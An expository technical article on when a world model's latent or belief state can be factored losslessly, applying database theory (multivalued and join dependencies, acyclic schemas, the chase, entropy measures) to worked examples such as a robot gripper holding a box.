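# When a learned world model can be split into independent factors without losing information

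## What is being split, and what could be lost?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations, and often rewards, from past observations and actions. Robots and game-playing agents use world models to try out actions before taking them. Researchers often want to split a world model into parts, most commonly a part that the agent's actions can affect and a part that changes regardless of them. Smaller parts take less memory to store and are easier to inspect. But a split can also lose information. In the 1970s, database theorists worked out exactly when splitting a table of data does so. Their condition has a probabilistic form, which applies to the internal states of a world model.

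Beyond that core, usage varies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual formal version as three conditional distributions: the next state given the current state and action, the observation given the state, and the reward given the state and action. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) keeps only the first and counts any approximation of it with bounded error as a world model.

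The "state" in these formulas is the latent state, the internal variables in which a world model stores the current situation. In the video game Pong, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the latent state must include the direction. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the latent state of DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, as a deterministic recurrent state and a set of discrete categorical variables. Each categorical variable takes one value from a fixed list, so this second component resembles a row in a table. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which compresses video frames into continuous numbers instead. A finite table cannot list all the possible values of those numbers, but the probabilistic form of the theory still applies.

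An agent rarely observes everything that matters, so a predictor also needs a belief state, which is its probability distribution over latent states given what it has observed. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Beliefs in feedback*. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead defines a belief state as any summary of the history that gives the same expectation as the full history for every bounded function of the future. A distribution over latent states meets this definition, and so can a more compressed summary that omits latent details irrelevant to the future.

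Splitting saves the most dimensions in belief states. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, describe a case with five factors, each with a three-dimensional latent space. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

### Relations, projections and joins

In database theory a relation is a table whose rows are the combinations of values that are possible. The textbook chapter *Multivalued Dependencies, Join Dependencies and Further Normal Forms* uses an airline timetable, in which a row means that a flight operates on that day and can use that type of plane:

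| Flight | Plane | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 747 | Monday |
| 106 | 747 | Thursday |
| 106 | 1011 | Monday |
| 106 | 1011 | Thursday |
| 204 | 707 | Wednesday |
| 204 | 727 | Wednesday |

A projection is the table left after keeping only some columns and removing duplicate rows. Projecting the timetable onto flight and day leaves three rows (106 on Monday, 106 on Thursday, 204 on Wednesday). Projecting it onto flight and plane leaves four rows.

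A join merges two tables by combining their rows wherever the common columns agree. The two small tables have the flight number in common. Flight 106 has two days and two planes, which makes four combinations, and flight 204 has one day and two planes, which makes two. The join therefore has the same six rows as the original table. This split is lossless, meaning that one can rebuild the original exactly from the parts. The flight number, which both tables keep, is the shared part, written X.

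### The gripper and the box

The running example is a robot gripper, A, and a box, E. Each is either on the left or on the right. A contact variable, C, is either "free" or "holding". When C is "free", the gripper and the box can each be on either side, so all four combinations of positions occur. When C is "holding", the box is on the same side as the gripper, so only two combinations occur.

| Contact C | Gripper A | Box E |
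|---|---|---|
| free | left | left |
| free | left | right |
| free | right | left |
| free | right | right |
| holding | left | left |
| holding | right | right |

Suppose an engineer splits this table into a gripper part (C and A) and a box part (C and E), which share the contact variable C. Each projection has four rows: free-left, free-right, holding-left and holding-right. Joining them gives eight combinations, four for "free" and four for "holding". Two of these are spurious combinations, meaning rows that were not in the original table: the gripper on the left holding a box on the right, and the reverse.

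The engineer has lost the knowledge that two combinations cannot happen, even though the table has grown. According to the University of Washington's *Lossless Join Decompositions*, rejoining the pieces always brings back every original row, and the split is lossless only if it brings back no other rows. The flights can be split without losing information and the gripper cannot, because the remaining values in the timetable combine freely once the shared part is known, while those in the "holding" rows do not.

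### Where the loss begins

Cutting a state vector into blocks of coordinates loses no information, provided the blocks stay together. For example, the state (holding, left, left) can be cut into the blocks (holding, left) and (left), and putting them side by side again restores it. This works for any vector and any cut, including cuts that make no sense. Dividing a world model's latent state into a "gripper block" and a "box block" therefore neither loses nor adds information by itself.

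A system loses information when it stores, believes, predicts or recombines the parts separately, because it then drops the association between them. Storage is the simplest case. For example, a robot might log a thousand moments, with gripper positions in one file, box positions in another, and the same time stamps in both. The time stamp is a shared part that determines both positions, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) proves that a split is always lossless when a shared part determines either of the two sides, for probability distributions as well as for plain tables. If someone deletes the time stamps and shuffles each file, the files still show how often the gripper was on the left and how often the box was, but no longer whether they were there at the same time.

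When a belief is split, the lost information shows up at the next observation. Suppose the robot knows that it is holding the box, but not whether they are on the left or the right, which are equally likely. Its joint belief gives probability ½ to the gripper and box both being on the left, and ½ to both being on the right. Separate beliefs about the gripper and the box would each correctly give probability ½ to the left. But multiplying them gives each of the four combinations probability ¼, so half of the probability is now on situations that cannot occur. If a sensor then detects the gripper on the left, the joint belief updates to certainty that the box is also on the left, while the separate belief about the box stays at ½.

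A belief that already equals the product of its parts has no association to lose. Ehrlich and colleagues note that the factors then fully determine the whole, so a system can store them side by side without loss. When observations leave the factors correlated, according to Shai and colleagues, the separate form discards the correlations and the predictions get worse. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) gives a precise sense to what goes missing. It separates a probability table over two-valued variables into statistics of the individual variables and relations among them, and shows that the two recombine uniquely. Separate beliefs keep the statistics and drop the relations. (The result assumes that no entry of the table is zero, so it covers the "free" rows of the running example but not the "holding" rows.)

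Working systems have run into this problem when making predictions. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2024) points out that world models in Dreamer's family predict "product laws" rather than the joint distribution of future latent states. Such a model draws each latent variable independently given the recurrent state, which is exact only if the variables really are independent given that state. Autoregressive models avoid the problem by drawing the variables one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, though this can take longer. *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a model with independent draws and suggests that they may explain why objects in its predictions sometimes duplicate or move incoherently, but does not test this. *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous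 Dependence* (2024) gives an example from human motion, where a model that ignores how the knee and ankle depend on each other at the same instant can generate a leg bent at a distorted angle.

The clearest demonstration comes from diffusion language models rather than world models, because the same network can fill in missing words either simultaneously or one at a time. When it fills in several at once, it treats them as independent given the rest of the text. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "He is from" followed by two blanks. Filling both blanks at once can produce "San York", a mix of San Diego and New York, but the same network produces real places when it fills them in one after the other. The network had therefore learned which words go together, but choosing the words independently lost that information.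 Adding a small layer that models the words jointly raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 34.0% to 56.4% with generation limited to 64 steps.

Making each part more accurate does not prevent the loss, as *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. In its example, the most likely output of separate prediction is "Harry Wars". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "Harry Potter" has probability 0.40, "Star Wars" 0.35 and "Clone Wars" 0.25. The most likely first word is then "Harry" (0.40) and the most likely second word is "Wars" (0.60). Separate prediction therefore gives "Harry Wars", which never occurs, a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for "Star Wars" and 0.16 for "Harry Potter". The separate distributions can bound the size of the loss but cannot determine it, as Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues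 (2026) explain in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*.

The parts can be different moments as well as different objects. Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, considers a robot that will pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. A model can predict both possibilities correctly for every future frame, but if it chooses between them separately at each frame, it can produce a path that switches between left and right. Huang instead draws the choice once and uses it for the whole trajectory. In database terms, the choice becomes a shared part included in every frame.

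Recombination carries the same risk. Taking the gripper from one remembered state and the box from another can pair values that never occurred together.

### Five meanings of "without losing information"

Whether a split loses anything depends on what has to survive it. At least five things could be meant, and they come apart.

1. The set of possible states: the rebuilt model allows exactly the combinations that the original allowed. This can hold while the probabilities go wrong, for example if a free gripper usually hovers on the same side as the box, so that all four combinations remain possible but are not equally common.
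2. The probabilities of those states: every state gets the same probability as before. This can hold now and fail one step later, since a gripper whose position is independent of the box's can close on the box.
3. Predictions: the split model forecasts the same future observations. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that a latent state can keep everything it needs for this and still discard distinctions that affect reward.
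4. The quality of decisions: an agent that uses the split model does as well as one that uses the whole. This can survive where prediction does not, and Richens and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal although its choices reveal nothing about how the environment changes.
5. The identity of the real factors: one part corresponds to the actual gripper and the other to the actual box. An exact split does not guarantee this, because if all four "free" combinations are equally likely, "gripper side" and "same side or opposite sides" are also independent and also rebuild every state, though no object in the scene matches the second.

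Some implications do hold. Kim restates the standard result that an exact belief state, together with known models of transitions, observations and rewards, is enough to predict observations and compute optimal values. Keeping the whole belief is therefore safe for the third and fourth meanings, but it is computationally demanding. A model that learned only from passive observation may predict what usually follows without supporting any conclusion about what would follow a different action, unless it has further assumptions or data from interventions.

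Claims of disentanglement are about the fifth meaning. A representation is disentangled when its separate parts correspond to separate real factors of variation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) calls independent latent variables the standard assumption of that field. However, real factors are often dependent. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out that even a perfectly disentangled encoder then yields parts that carry information about one another. For example, a model that correctly represents a gripper and the box it holds in separate parts will have two strongly associated parts. If the parts were independent, they would represent something other than the gripper and the box.

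### What the literature already connects

The database side of the subject is long settled. *Logical reduction of relations* (2024) credits Delobel, Fagin and Zaniolo with introducing the multivalued dependency around 1977. This is the condition that once X is fixed, the values of Y and Z combine freely. *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits* applies the idea outside databases, using it on truth tables to break a circuit into smaller ones.

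Several papers also make the link from tables to probability. *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies* (2013) uses a generalized multivalued dependency that it traces to work by Wong and colleagues in 1994, and *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) recounts how Lee connected database dependencies with entropy in the 1980s. *Conditional independence on semiring relations* (2023) gives the most general result, for tables whose rows carry weights, where a weight can be a yes or no, a count or a probability. Under mild conditions on the weights, a split is lossless exactly when the two sides are conditionally independent given the shared part, so one theorem covers both plain tables and probability distributions.

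In machine learning, Shai et al. and Ehrlich et al. have published conditions under which keeping a separate belief about each factor loses no information, along with experiments on whether trained networks use such separate beliefs. They derive the conditions using tensor products of operators, not joins or multivalued dependencies. They ask whether the factors are independent given the sequence of observations so far, so in database terms that sequence is the shared part.

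No published work seems to make the whole connection from lossless joins, through beliefs and dynamics, to the decisions of an agent with a learned world model. Treating latent states as the rows of a relation is a straightforward application of known theorems, because they hold whatever the columns stand for. But the theorems do not specify which columns to use. The columns are already labelled in the gripper example, whereas in a trained model someone has to find them first, and whether a split is lossless can depend on the columns chosen.

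## When can a table of possible states be split exactly?

Fagin (1977), in *Multivalued Dependencies and a New Normal Form for Relational Databases*, proved that a table splits exactly into two parts if and only if it satisfies a multivalued dependency. This means that among rows with the same values in the columns the two parts share, every setting of one part's remaining columns appears with every setting of the other's.

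### Fagin's theorem

The columns of a table R fall into three groups, a shared group X and two groups to be separated, Y and Z. For values x and z that occur together in a row, let Y(x, z) be the set of Y-values that appear with them. X multidetermines Y, written X ↠ Y, if, for each x, Y(x, z) is the same for every z that occurs with x.

The theorem is that R(X, Y, Z) is the join of its projections on XY and XZ exactly when X ↠ Y.

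The join always contains every row of R, so the only question is whether it contains anything else.

Suppose X ↠ Y, and take any row (x, y, z) of the join. The pair (x, y) comes from some row (x, y, z′) of R, so y belongs to Y(x, z′). The pair (x, z) also comes from a row of R, so z occurs with x. The dependency then makes Y(x, z′) and Y(x, z) equal, so y belongs to Y(x, z), which means (x, y, z) is in R.

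Suppose instead that the join adds no rows. Let z and z′ both occur with x, and let y be any member of Y(x, z′). Then (x, y) is in one projection and (x, z) is in the other, so the join contains (x, y, z). By assumption R contains it too, so y belongs to Y(x, z). Exchanging z and z′ gives the reverse inclusion, so the two sets are equal and X ↠ Y holds.

Fagin's proof uses an equivalent condition that is easier to check. If R contains (x, y, z) and (x, y′, z′), it must also contain (x, y′, z) and (x, y, z′). For a world model, this means that two possible states with the same shared part can swap their Y-values and both results are still possible, which is exactly the condition for safely recombining parts of remembered states.

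Fagin's main example is a table of employees, their children and their salary histories. These are the four rows for an employee named Gauss:

| Employee | Child | Salary | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss | Gwendolyn | $40K | 1975 |
| Gauss | Gwendolyn | $50K | 1976 |
| Gauss | Greta | $40K | 1975 |
| Gauss | Greta | $50K | 1976 |

The same two children, Gwendolyn and Greta, appear with both ($40K, 1975) and ($50K, 1976). The other employees, Hilbert and Pythagoras, have only one child each, so their rows also satisfy the condition. Employee therefore multidetermines child, and the table splits without loss into one table of employees and children and another of employees, salaries and years. The split also avoids repeating an employee's whole salary history for every child, as the original table does.

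Deleting one row is enough to break this. Without (Gauss, Greta, $50K, 1976), the children who appear with ($40K, 1975) are still Gwendolyn and Greta, but only Gwendolyn appears with ($50K, 1976). The projections do not change, because other rows still contain the pair (Gauss, Greta) and the triple (Gauss, $50K, 1976). Joining the projections brings the deleted row back as a spurious combination, so the split cannot distinguish the smaller table from the larger one.

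Salary and year have to stay in the same table. If separate salary and year tables shared only the employee column, joining them would pair Gauss's $50K salary with 1975, when he earned $40K. Fagin describes salary and year as "in some sense a 'cluster'". He proved that if X multidetermines two overlapping groups of columns, it also multidetermines their overlap and whatever is left of each. Splitting the groups until none divides further therefore gives the same result in any order. Choosing the shared part is harder than splitting the remaining columns, but once an engineer has chosen it, there is a single finest lossless split.

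### When the shared part determines one side

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is for X to functionally determine Y, meaning that any two rows with the same X-value also have the same Y-value. The set Y(x, z) then has exactly one member, which is the same for every z, so X ↠ Y holds and the split is lossless. This special case is Heath's theorem, which predates Fagin's and goes back to *Unacceptable file operations in a relational data base* (1971). Jaffray (2024), in *Heath's Theorem*, illustrates it with a table of names, towns and regions, in which each town lies in one region. The table splits into a list of names with their towns and a list of towns with their regions. The join uses the second list to look up each person's region.

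Heath's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Gauss has two children and two salaries, so the employee determines neither the child nor the salary, but the table can still be split exactly. A robot that rebuilds its logs from separate files by timestamp relies on a functional dependency. The free movement of a gripper and a box is a multivalued dependency that does not come from a functional dependency.

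Fagin's condition is also symmetric in Y and Z. Its definition gives them different roles, but joining two tables gives the same result in either order, so X ↠ Y holds exactly when X ↠ Z does. This property is called complementation. For example, if the employee multidetermines the child, it also multidetermines the pair of salary and year. Functional dependencies lack this symmetry, since a town determines its region but not which person lives there.

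More importantly for latent states, whether X functionally determines Y depends only on the columns X and Y, whereas a multivalued dependency also depends on every other column in the table. If we drop the salary column from Gauss's rows, each child appears with both years, so the employee multidetermines the year. With the salaries included, this fails because $50K occurs only with 1976. Fagin proved that removing columns outside the shared part, by contrast, preserves a multivalued dependency. Finding that a robot's position variables split exactly therefore doesn't show that they will still do so when velocities are included.

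### Splitting the gripper table

*Multivalued Dependencies, Join Dependencies and Further Normal Forms* gives a way of testing the condition by counting, without computing a join. For each value of the shared part, count the rows, the different Y-values and the different Z-values. The split is lossless exactly when the number of rows is always the product of the other two. Applied to the gripper table with contact as the shared part, the count is:

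| Contact | Rows | Gripper sides | Box sides | Rows after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| holding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The "free" rows pass. The "holding" rows fail by two, which are the two spurious combinations.

The table has no useful two-way split in its original columns. The two pieces could share the gripper's side or the box's side instead, or share nothing and divide the three columns between them. Including the split already tried, but not those in which one piece is the whole table, there are six possibilities, and each rebuilds eight rows rather than six.

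It does have one after adding a column. Let the grasp place be "left" or "right" when the gripper is holding the box, and "none" when it is not:

| Contact | Grasp place | Gripper | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | none | left | left |
| free | none | left | right |
| free | none | right | left |
| free | none | right | right |
| holding | left | left | left |
| holding | right | right | right |

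Now share both contact and grasp place. When the grasp place is "none", two gripper sides and two box sides give four rows. When it is "left", one gripper side and one box side give one row, and the same goes for "right". The join has exactly six rows, with nothing spurious. (Contact has become redundant here, because the grasp place determines it.)

So contact between two objects does not rule out an exact split. "Holding" was too coarse a description because it recorded that the gripper and the box were together but not where. Any association between the two sides has to go into the shared part, and here that is only the grasp place. With 100 possible positions, the full table has 10,100 rows, 10,000 for the free gripper and 100 for the holding one. The gripper part and the box part need 200 rows each, 100 for the free gripper and 100 for the holding one. With only two sides, the split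 therefore saves rows when the gripper is free but not when it is holding the box.

This remedy can go too far. If the shared part includes contact and the gripper's side, the gripper piece has nothing of its own and the box piece is the whole original table. The split is lossless but separates nothing. The textbook calls such a dependency trivial. It also notes a related case, in which the shared part is different in every row. Both projections then have as many rows as the original, so the split saves nothing. A timestamp has this effect, as would a latent variable that encoded the complete state. To be informative, a claim that a world model splits losslessly must therefore include the size of the shared part.

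Adding a newly computed column to the shared part can also break a lossless split, although moving an existing column into it from one of the two sides never does, as Fagin pointed out. The four "free" rows split exactly into gripper and box with nothing shared. Suppose the engineer adds a shared column that records whether the two are on the same side or on opposite sides. Among the "same" rows, the gripper can be on the left or the right and so can the box, but only two of those four combinations occur. The same is true of the "opposite" rows, so the join has eight rows where the original had four. The gripper and box were independent, but they become dependent once the new column's value is fixed, because that value depends on both.

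If the shared part is empty, the table must contain every combination of its Y-values with its Z-values. Researchers who describe a model's factors as fully independent are claiming this kind of split, and a single impossible combination of factor values rules it out.

### Three or more parts

A world model may have many parts, and testing them in pairs is not always enough. Consider two tables of three bits, each with four rows:

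| Even number of ones | At most one on |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 011 | 100 |
| 101 | 010 |
| 110 | 001 |

In the parity table, on the left, every row has an even number of ones. Any two of the three bits take all four combinations, so the pairwise projections exclude nothing. Joining the three projections gives all eight triples, four of which are not in the table. Comparing the variables two at a time would therefore reveal no constraint, even though any two bits determine the third.

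The original gripper table fails in the same way. Each pair of its three columns (contact, gripper side and box side) takes all four combinations. The table's only constraint involves all three columns at once, so even joining all three pairwise projections gives all eight possible rows.

A richer shared part solved the problem for the gripper, but it can't for the parity table. Suppose some shared part allowed a lossless split that separated one bit from the other two. If that bit could still take both values with the shared part fixed, the join would contain two rows that differed only in that bit. One of them would have an odd number of ones, so it would not be in the original table. The shared part must therefore already determine the bit that the split was supposed to separate.

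The at-most-one table can be split exactly into its three pairwise projections, but not into any two of them. It could describe a robot with three motors on a power supply that can run only one at a time. Each pairwise projection has the rows 00, 01 and 10, and lacks only the row in which both motors are on. Joining all three projections excludes every triple with two or more motors on, which leaves the original four rows. Joining only the table for motors 1 and 2 with the table for motors 1 and 3 gives five rows, because it also allows motors 2 and 3 to run together while motor 1 is off. By symmetry, the other two pairs of projections fail too.

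A table satisfies a join dependency when it equals the join of its projections onto some list of parts. A multivalued dependency is a join dependency with two parts. Beeri, Bernstein and Goodman (1978), in *A Sophisticate's Introduction to Database Normalization Theory*, report that the motors example generalizes beyond three parts. For every number of parts above two, some splits are lossless even though no smaller selection of the same parts is.

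Kenig and Weinberger (2023), in *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies*, measure the loss from a split as the number of spurious rows divided by the number of original rows. For the examples so far, this gives:

| Table | Parts | Original rows | Rows after joining | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | two, sharing contact | 6 | 8 | 1/3 |
| Gripper | two, sharing contact and grasp place | 6 | 6 | 0 |
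| Parity | three pairs | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| At most one | two pairs | 4 | 5 | 1/4 |
| At most one | three pairs | 4 | 4 | 0 |

This measure counts rows and ignores how often each one occurs, which the entropy versions of these conditions take into account.

Situations like the motors are easy to find in physical scenes. Suppose three boxes can each stand in any of three or more places, but no two can be in the same place. This rule concerns pairs of boxes, so the three pairwise tables rebuild the full table exactly. But a model that kept only the tables for pairs 1–2 and 1–3 would allow boxes 2 and 3 to be in the same place.

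### Acyclic schemas and join trees

The way the parts overlap distinguishes the motors from splits that one can handle two parts at a time. Database theorists call a list of parts a schema. A schema is acyclic if one can arrange its parts in a tree, called a join tree, so that the parts containing any given column form a connected subtree.

To get an example, give the robot's box a lid. On the left the lid can be open or closed, but on the right a shelf keeps it closed. With the grasp place standing in for contact, the state has four columns: grasp place, gripper side, box side and lid. The table has nine rows, and it splits into three parts:

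- grasp place and gripper side (four rows)
- grasp place and box side (four rows)
- box side and lid (three rows)

Placing the parts in a line, in this order, gives a join tree because parts that share a column are neighbours. The first two parts share the grasp place, and the last two share the box side. Each of the other two columns is in only one part.

The pairs of motors have no join tree. Any tree with three parts is a line, so one pair has to be in the middle. If the order is 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, then motor 1 is in both end parts but not in the middle one. Putting a different pair in the middle causes the same problem for a different motor.

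Trying out trees is slow when the list of parts is long. *Acyclic Database Schemes*, a chapter of the same textbook as the counting test, describes a quicker procedure called Graham reduction. It has two rules: delete any column that occurs in only one part, and delete any part whose columns all lie within another part. The schema is acyclic exactly when these rules eventually delete everything. In the example with the lid, the first rule deletes the gripper side, which occurs in only one part. That part now contains only the grasp place, so it lies within the part for grasp place and box side, and the second rule deletes it. The rules delete the lid and its part in the same way, and then the last part. With the motors, every column occurs in two parts and no part lies within another, so neither rule applies.

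When a split is acyclic, the complicated condition for losslessness can be replaced by several simple ones. An acyclic split into m parts is lossless exactly when m − 1 multivalued dependencies hold, one for each edge of the join tree. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved this central result in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), and the version here follows Kenig and Weinberger. Each edge connects two parts, and the columns they share are X in that edge's dependency. Removing the edge divides the tree in two, and the remaining columns on each side are Y and Z.

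The lid example has three parts and two edges, so it must meet two conditions. Given the grasp place, the gripper's side must combine freely with the box's side and the lid. Given the box's side, the lid must combine freely with the grasp place and the gripper's side. The table meets both conditions. With no grasp, for instance, there are two gripper sides and three combinations of box side and lid, so free combination would give six rows, and the table has six.

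These two conditions are enough because an engineer can split the table in two steps. The condition on the grasp place lets the engineer split off the gripper part without losing information, which leaves a table of the grasp place, the box side and the lid. The condition on the box side still holds in this smaller table, because removing columns outside the shared part of a multivalued dependency doesn't break it, so the engineer can split off the lid as well.

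If three parts rebuild a table exactly, merging two of them gives a lossless split into two pieces. In the lid example, merging the two parts that contain the box side leaves pieces that share only the grasp place, which gives the useful condition above. In the cyclic motor example, merging two pairs gives a piece with all three motors, which is the whole table. Every two-way split that follows from the motors' three-way split is therefore trivial, and together these splits don't guarantee the three-way split. *Acyclic Database Schemes* proves the general result that the two-way splits that follow from a many-way split guarantee it only if the schema is acyclic.

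If a model's parts come from separate modules and its schema is cyclic, checking that the modules agree in pairs is not enough. Suppose there are three switches with two positions each. One table requires switches 1 and 2 to be in different positions, a second requires this of switches 2 and 3, and a third of switches 1 and 3. Every row in each table has a matching row in each of the others, yet no setting of the switches satisfies all three tables. The same chapter proves that in an acyclic schema, tables that agree in pairs always agree as a whole.

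Cycles can also mean that putting a state table back together takes more computation. In the motor example, joining the first two projections gives five rows, and joining the third reduces them to four. If every pair of tables already agrees, an acyclic schema always has a join order in which no intermediate result has more rows than the final one.

It is less clear how often real data are acyclic. Beeri, Fagin and colleagues wrote in *Properties of acyclic database schemes* that one acyclic join dependency together with functional dependencies "appears powerful enough to describe most any real-world body of data". They meant databases, and there is little reason to expect the same of physical scenes, where three objects that exclude each other already form a cycle. However, a model with one shared part and any number of separate factors attached to it is always acyclic, because every column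 outside the shared part occurs only once. This design is common, and with m factors it needs only m − 1 tests, each done by counting.

### The chase

All these tests need the full table, which nobody has for a large state space. But an engineer may know some rules that every possible state obeys, and a procedure called the chase decides whether those rules guarantee a lossless split. The chase goes back to *The Theory of Joins in Relational Databases* (Aho, Beeri and Ullman, 1979), whose algorithms mainly handle functional dependencies. The textbook chapter *Project-Join Mappings, Tableaux, and the Chase* gives a general version that also accepts multivalued and join dependencies.

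The idea is to suppose that the join contains some row, and to work out from the rules whether that row must have been in the original table. Take the robot without its lid, and two rules:

1. The grasp place determines the contact.
2. Given the grasp place, the gripper's side combines freely with the contact and the box's side.

Do these rules guarantee that the table splits into three parts, each pairing the grasp place with one of the other columns? Suppose that the join contains the row (g, c, a, e), for grasp place, contact, gripper and box. Each part must have got its pair of values from some row of the original table. The rest of that row is unknown, so it gets numbered symbols:

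| Where the known values come from | Grasp place | Contact | Gripper | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp place and contact | g | c | a₁ | e₁ |
| Grasp place and gripper | g | c₂ | a | e₂ |
| Grasp place and box | g | c₃ | a₃ | e |

All three rows have the same grasp place, so by rule 1 they have the same contact, and c₂ and c₃ both equal c. By rule 2, rows with the same grasp place can swap their gripper sides. Putting the middle row's gripper side into the bottom row gives (g, c, a, e), so the original table must contain this row. Since (g, c, a, e) stood for any row of the join, the join contains no spurious rows. The proof holds for any number of positions and doesn't require listing them.

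The same rules do not guarantee an exact split when the parts share only the contact. One part contains the grasp place, the contact and the gripper's side, and the other contains the contact and the box's side. The chase starts with the rows (g, c, a, e₁) and (g₂, c, a₂, e). These rows have the same contact, but both rules require rows with the same grasp place, so the chase stops without producing (g, c, a, e).

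The rows left at the end also show why the split is not exact. Let c be "holding", let g, a and e₁ be "left", and let g₂, a₂ and e be "right". The gripper then holds the box on the left in one row and on the right in the other. Both rows obey both rules, but joining their parts on contact produces a gripper on the left holding a box on the right, which is the spurious combination from the original example. Whenever the chase fails, its final table is a counterexample.

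The procedure always stops, because its rules never introduce new symbols and the existing ones can be arranged in only finitely many ways. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. According to Beeri, Bernstein and Goodman, the test takes polynomial time when all the rules are functional dependencies, but it may take exponential time with multivalued dependencies.

Proving from the rules that a split is exact gives a stronger guarantee than testing it on one table. If a robot has so far grasped the box only on the left, its log contains the four "free" rows and one "holding" row, and this five-row table splits exactly on contact alone. The chase would still reject the split, because the two rules allow a grasp on the right. The first such grasp would add a sixth row, and the split would then produce states in which the box is held from the wrong side.

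## What changes when states have probabilities, and what does a near miss cost?

In a table of possible states, a state that a robot meets every second counts the same as one it meets once a year. When states have probabilities, conditional independence replaces the multivalued dependency as the condition for a lossless split, and the error from a failed split is measured in bits instead of spurious rows. The two conditions agree when all rows are equally likely, but can differ otherwise.

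### Lee's theorem

The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average of log₂(1/p) over its values, where p is the probability of each value. Conditional mutual information combines four entropies:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(XY) + H(XZ) − H(X) − H(XYZ)

It is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent given X.

Lee proved in 1987 that if every row of a table has the same probability, X ↠ Y holds exactly when I(Y;Z|X) = 0. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) restates the theorem.

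Suppose the dependency holds. Then the rows that share a value x contain every combination of m Y-values and n Z-values, so there are mn of them. Since the rows are equally likely, each combination has probability 1/(mn) given x, which is the Y-value's probability, 1/m, times the Z-value's, 1/n. Y and Z are therefore independent given x.

Suppose instead that Y and Z are independent given x, and that y and z each occur with x. Then y and z each have positive probability given x. Their joint probability given x is the product of the two, so it is also positive, and the row (x, y, z) must be in the table.

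Only the first half of this argument uses the equal weights. Independence guarantees a multivalued dependency among the states with positive probability, whatever their weights, but a multivalued dependency doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the free gripper hovers on the box's side 80% of the time, so that each same-side row has probability 0.4 and each opposite-side row has probability 0.1. Splitting these four rows adds no spurious ones, but the gripper's side now gives 0.28 bits of information about the box's side, which separate gripper and box distributions would lose.

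Equal weights also disappear when someone ignores a column. In the full gripper table, each of the six rows has probability 1/6. If we drop the contact column, A (the gripper's side) and E (the box's side) take all four joint values, which looks like free combination. But each same-side pair comes from two rows, one "free" and one "holding", and each opposite-side pair comes from only one:

| Gripper A | Box E | Rows | Probability |
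|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 1/3 |
| left | right | 1 | 1/6 |
| right | left | 1 | 1/6 |
| right | right | 2 | 1/3 |

A and E therefore share about 0.08 bits of information. Kenig and Suciu give a five-row table with the same property, which is why they restrict the theorem to dependencies that mention every column. Checking that a few latent variables combine freely, while leaving out the rest, does not show that those few are independent.

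### The J-measure

Lee's theorem covers splits into more than two parts if the parts form a join tree. The J-measure of such a split adds up the entropies of the parts, subtracts the entropy of the columns shared along each edge, and subtracts the entropy of the whole:

J = Σ H(part) − Σ H(columns shared along an edge) − H(all columns)

With two parts, XY and XZ, J is I(Y;Z|X). Lee proved that if all rows are equally likely, an acyclic split is lossless exactly when J = 0. A list of parts can have several join trees, all of which give the same J.

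For the gripper table split on contact, the gripper part and the box part each have an entropy of 1.918 bits. Contact has 0.918 bits, and the whole table has log₂ 6 = 2.585. J is therefore 1.918 + 1.918 − 0.918 − 2.585 = 1/3 bit. This is the average over the rows, because the gripper's side gives one bit of information about the box's side in the third of the rows that are "holding" rows and none in the others.

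Kenig and Weinberger proved that J measures how far the true distribution, P, is from Q, the closest distribution that the split allows. The distance is the KL divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average of log₂(P/Q), in bits, over states drawn from P. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q assigns less probability to the states that occur.

Let P be the true distribution. A distribution factors over the tree if, for every edge, the two sides are independent given the columns that the edge shares. One such distribution, P_T, comes from multiplying the probabilities of the parts and dividing by the probabilities of the shared columns. For the gripper, P_T is P(C,A) × P(C,E) / P(C):

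| State | True probability | P_T |
|---|---|---|
| each of the four "free" rows | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| each of the two "holding" rows | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| each of the two spurious rows | 0 | 1/12 |

The "free" rows contribute nothing to the divergence. P_T halves the probability of each "holding" row, so the log ratio for those rows is one bit. They have a total probability of 1/3, so D(P‖P_T) is 1/3 bit, the same as J.

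This equality holds in general. The logarithm of P_T is the sum of the log-probabilities of the parts minus the sum of those of the shared columns. Averaging its negative over P gives Σ H(part) − Σ H(shared columns). Subtracting H(all columns) from this average gives D(P‖P_T), and J is defined as the same difference.

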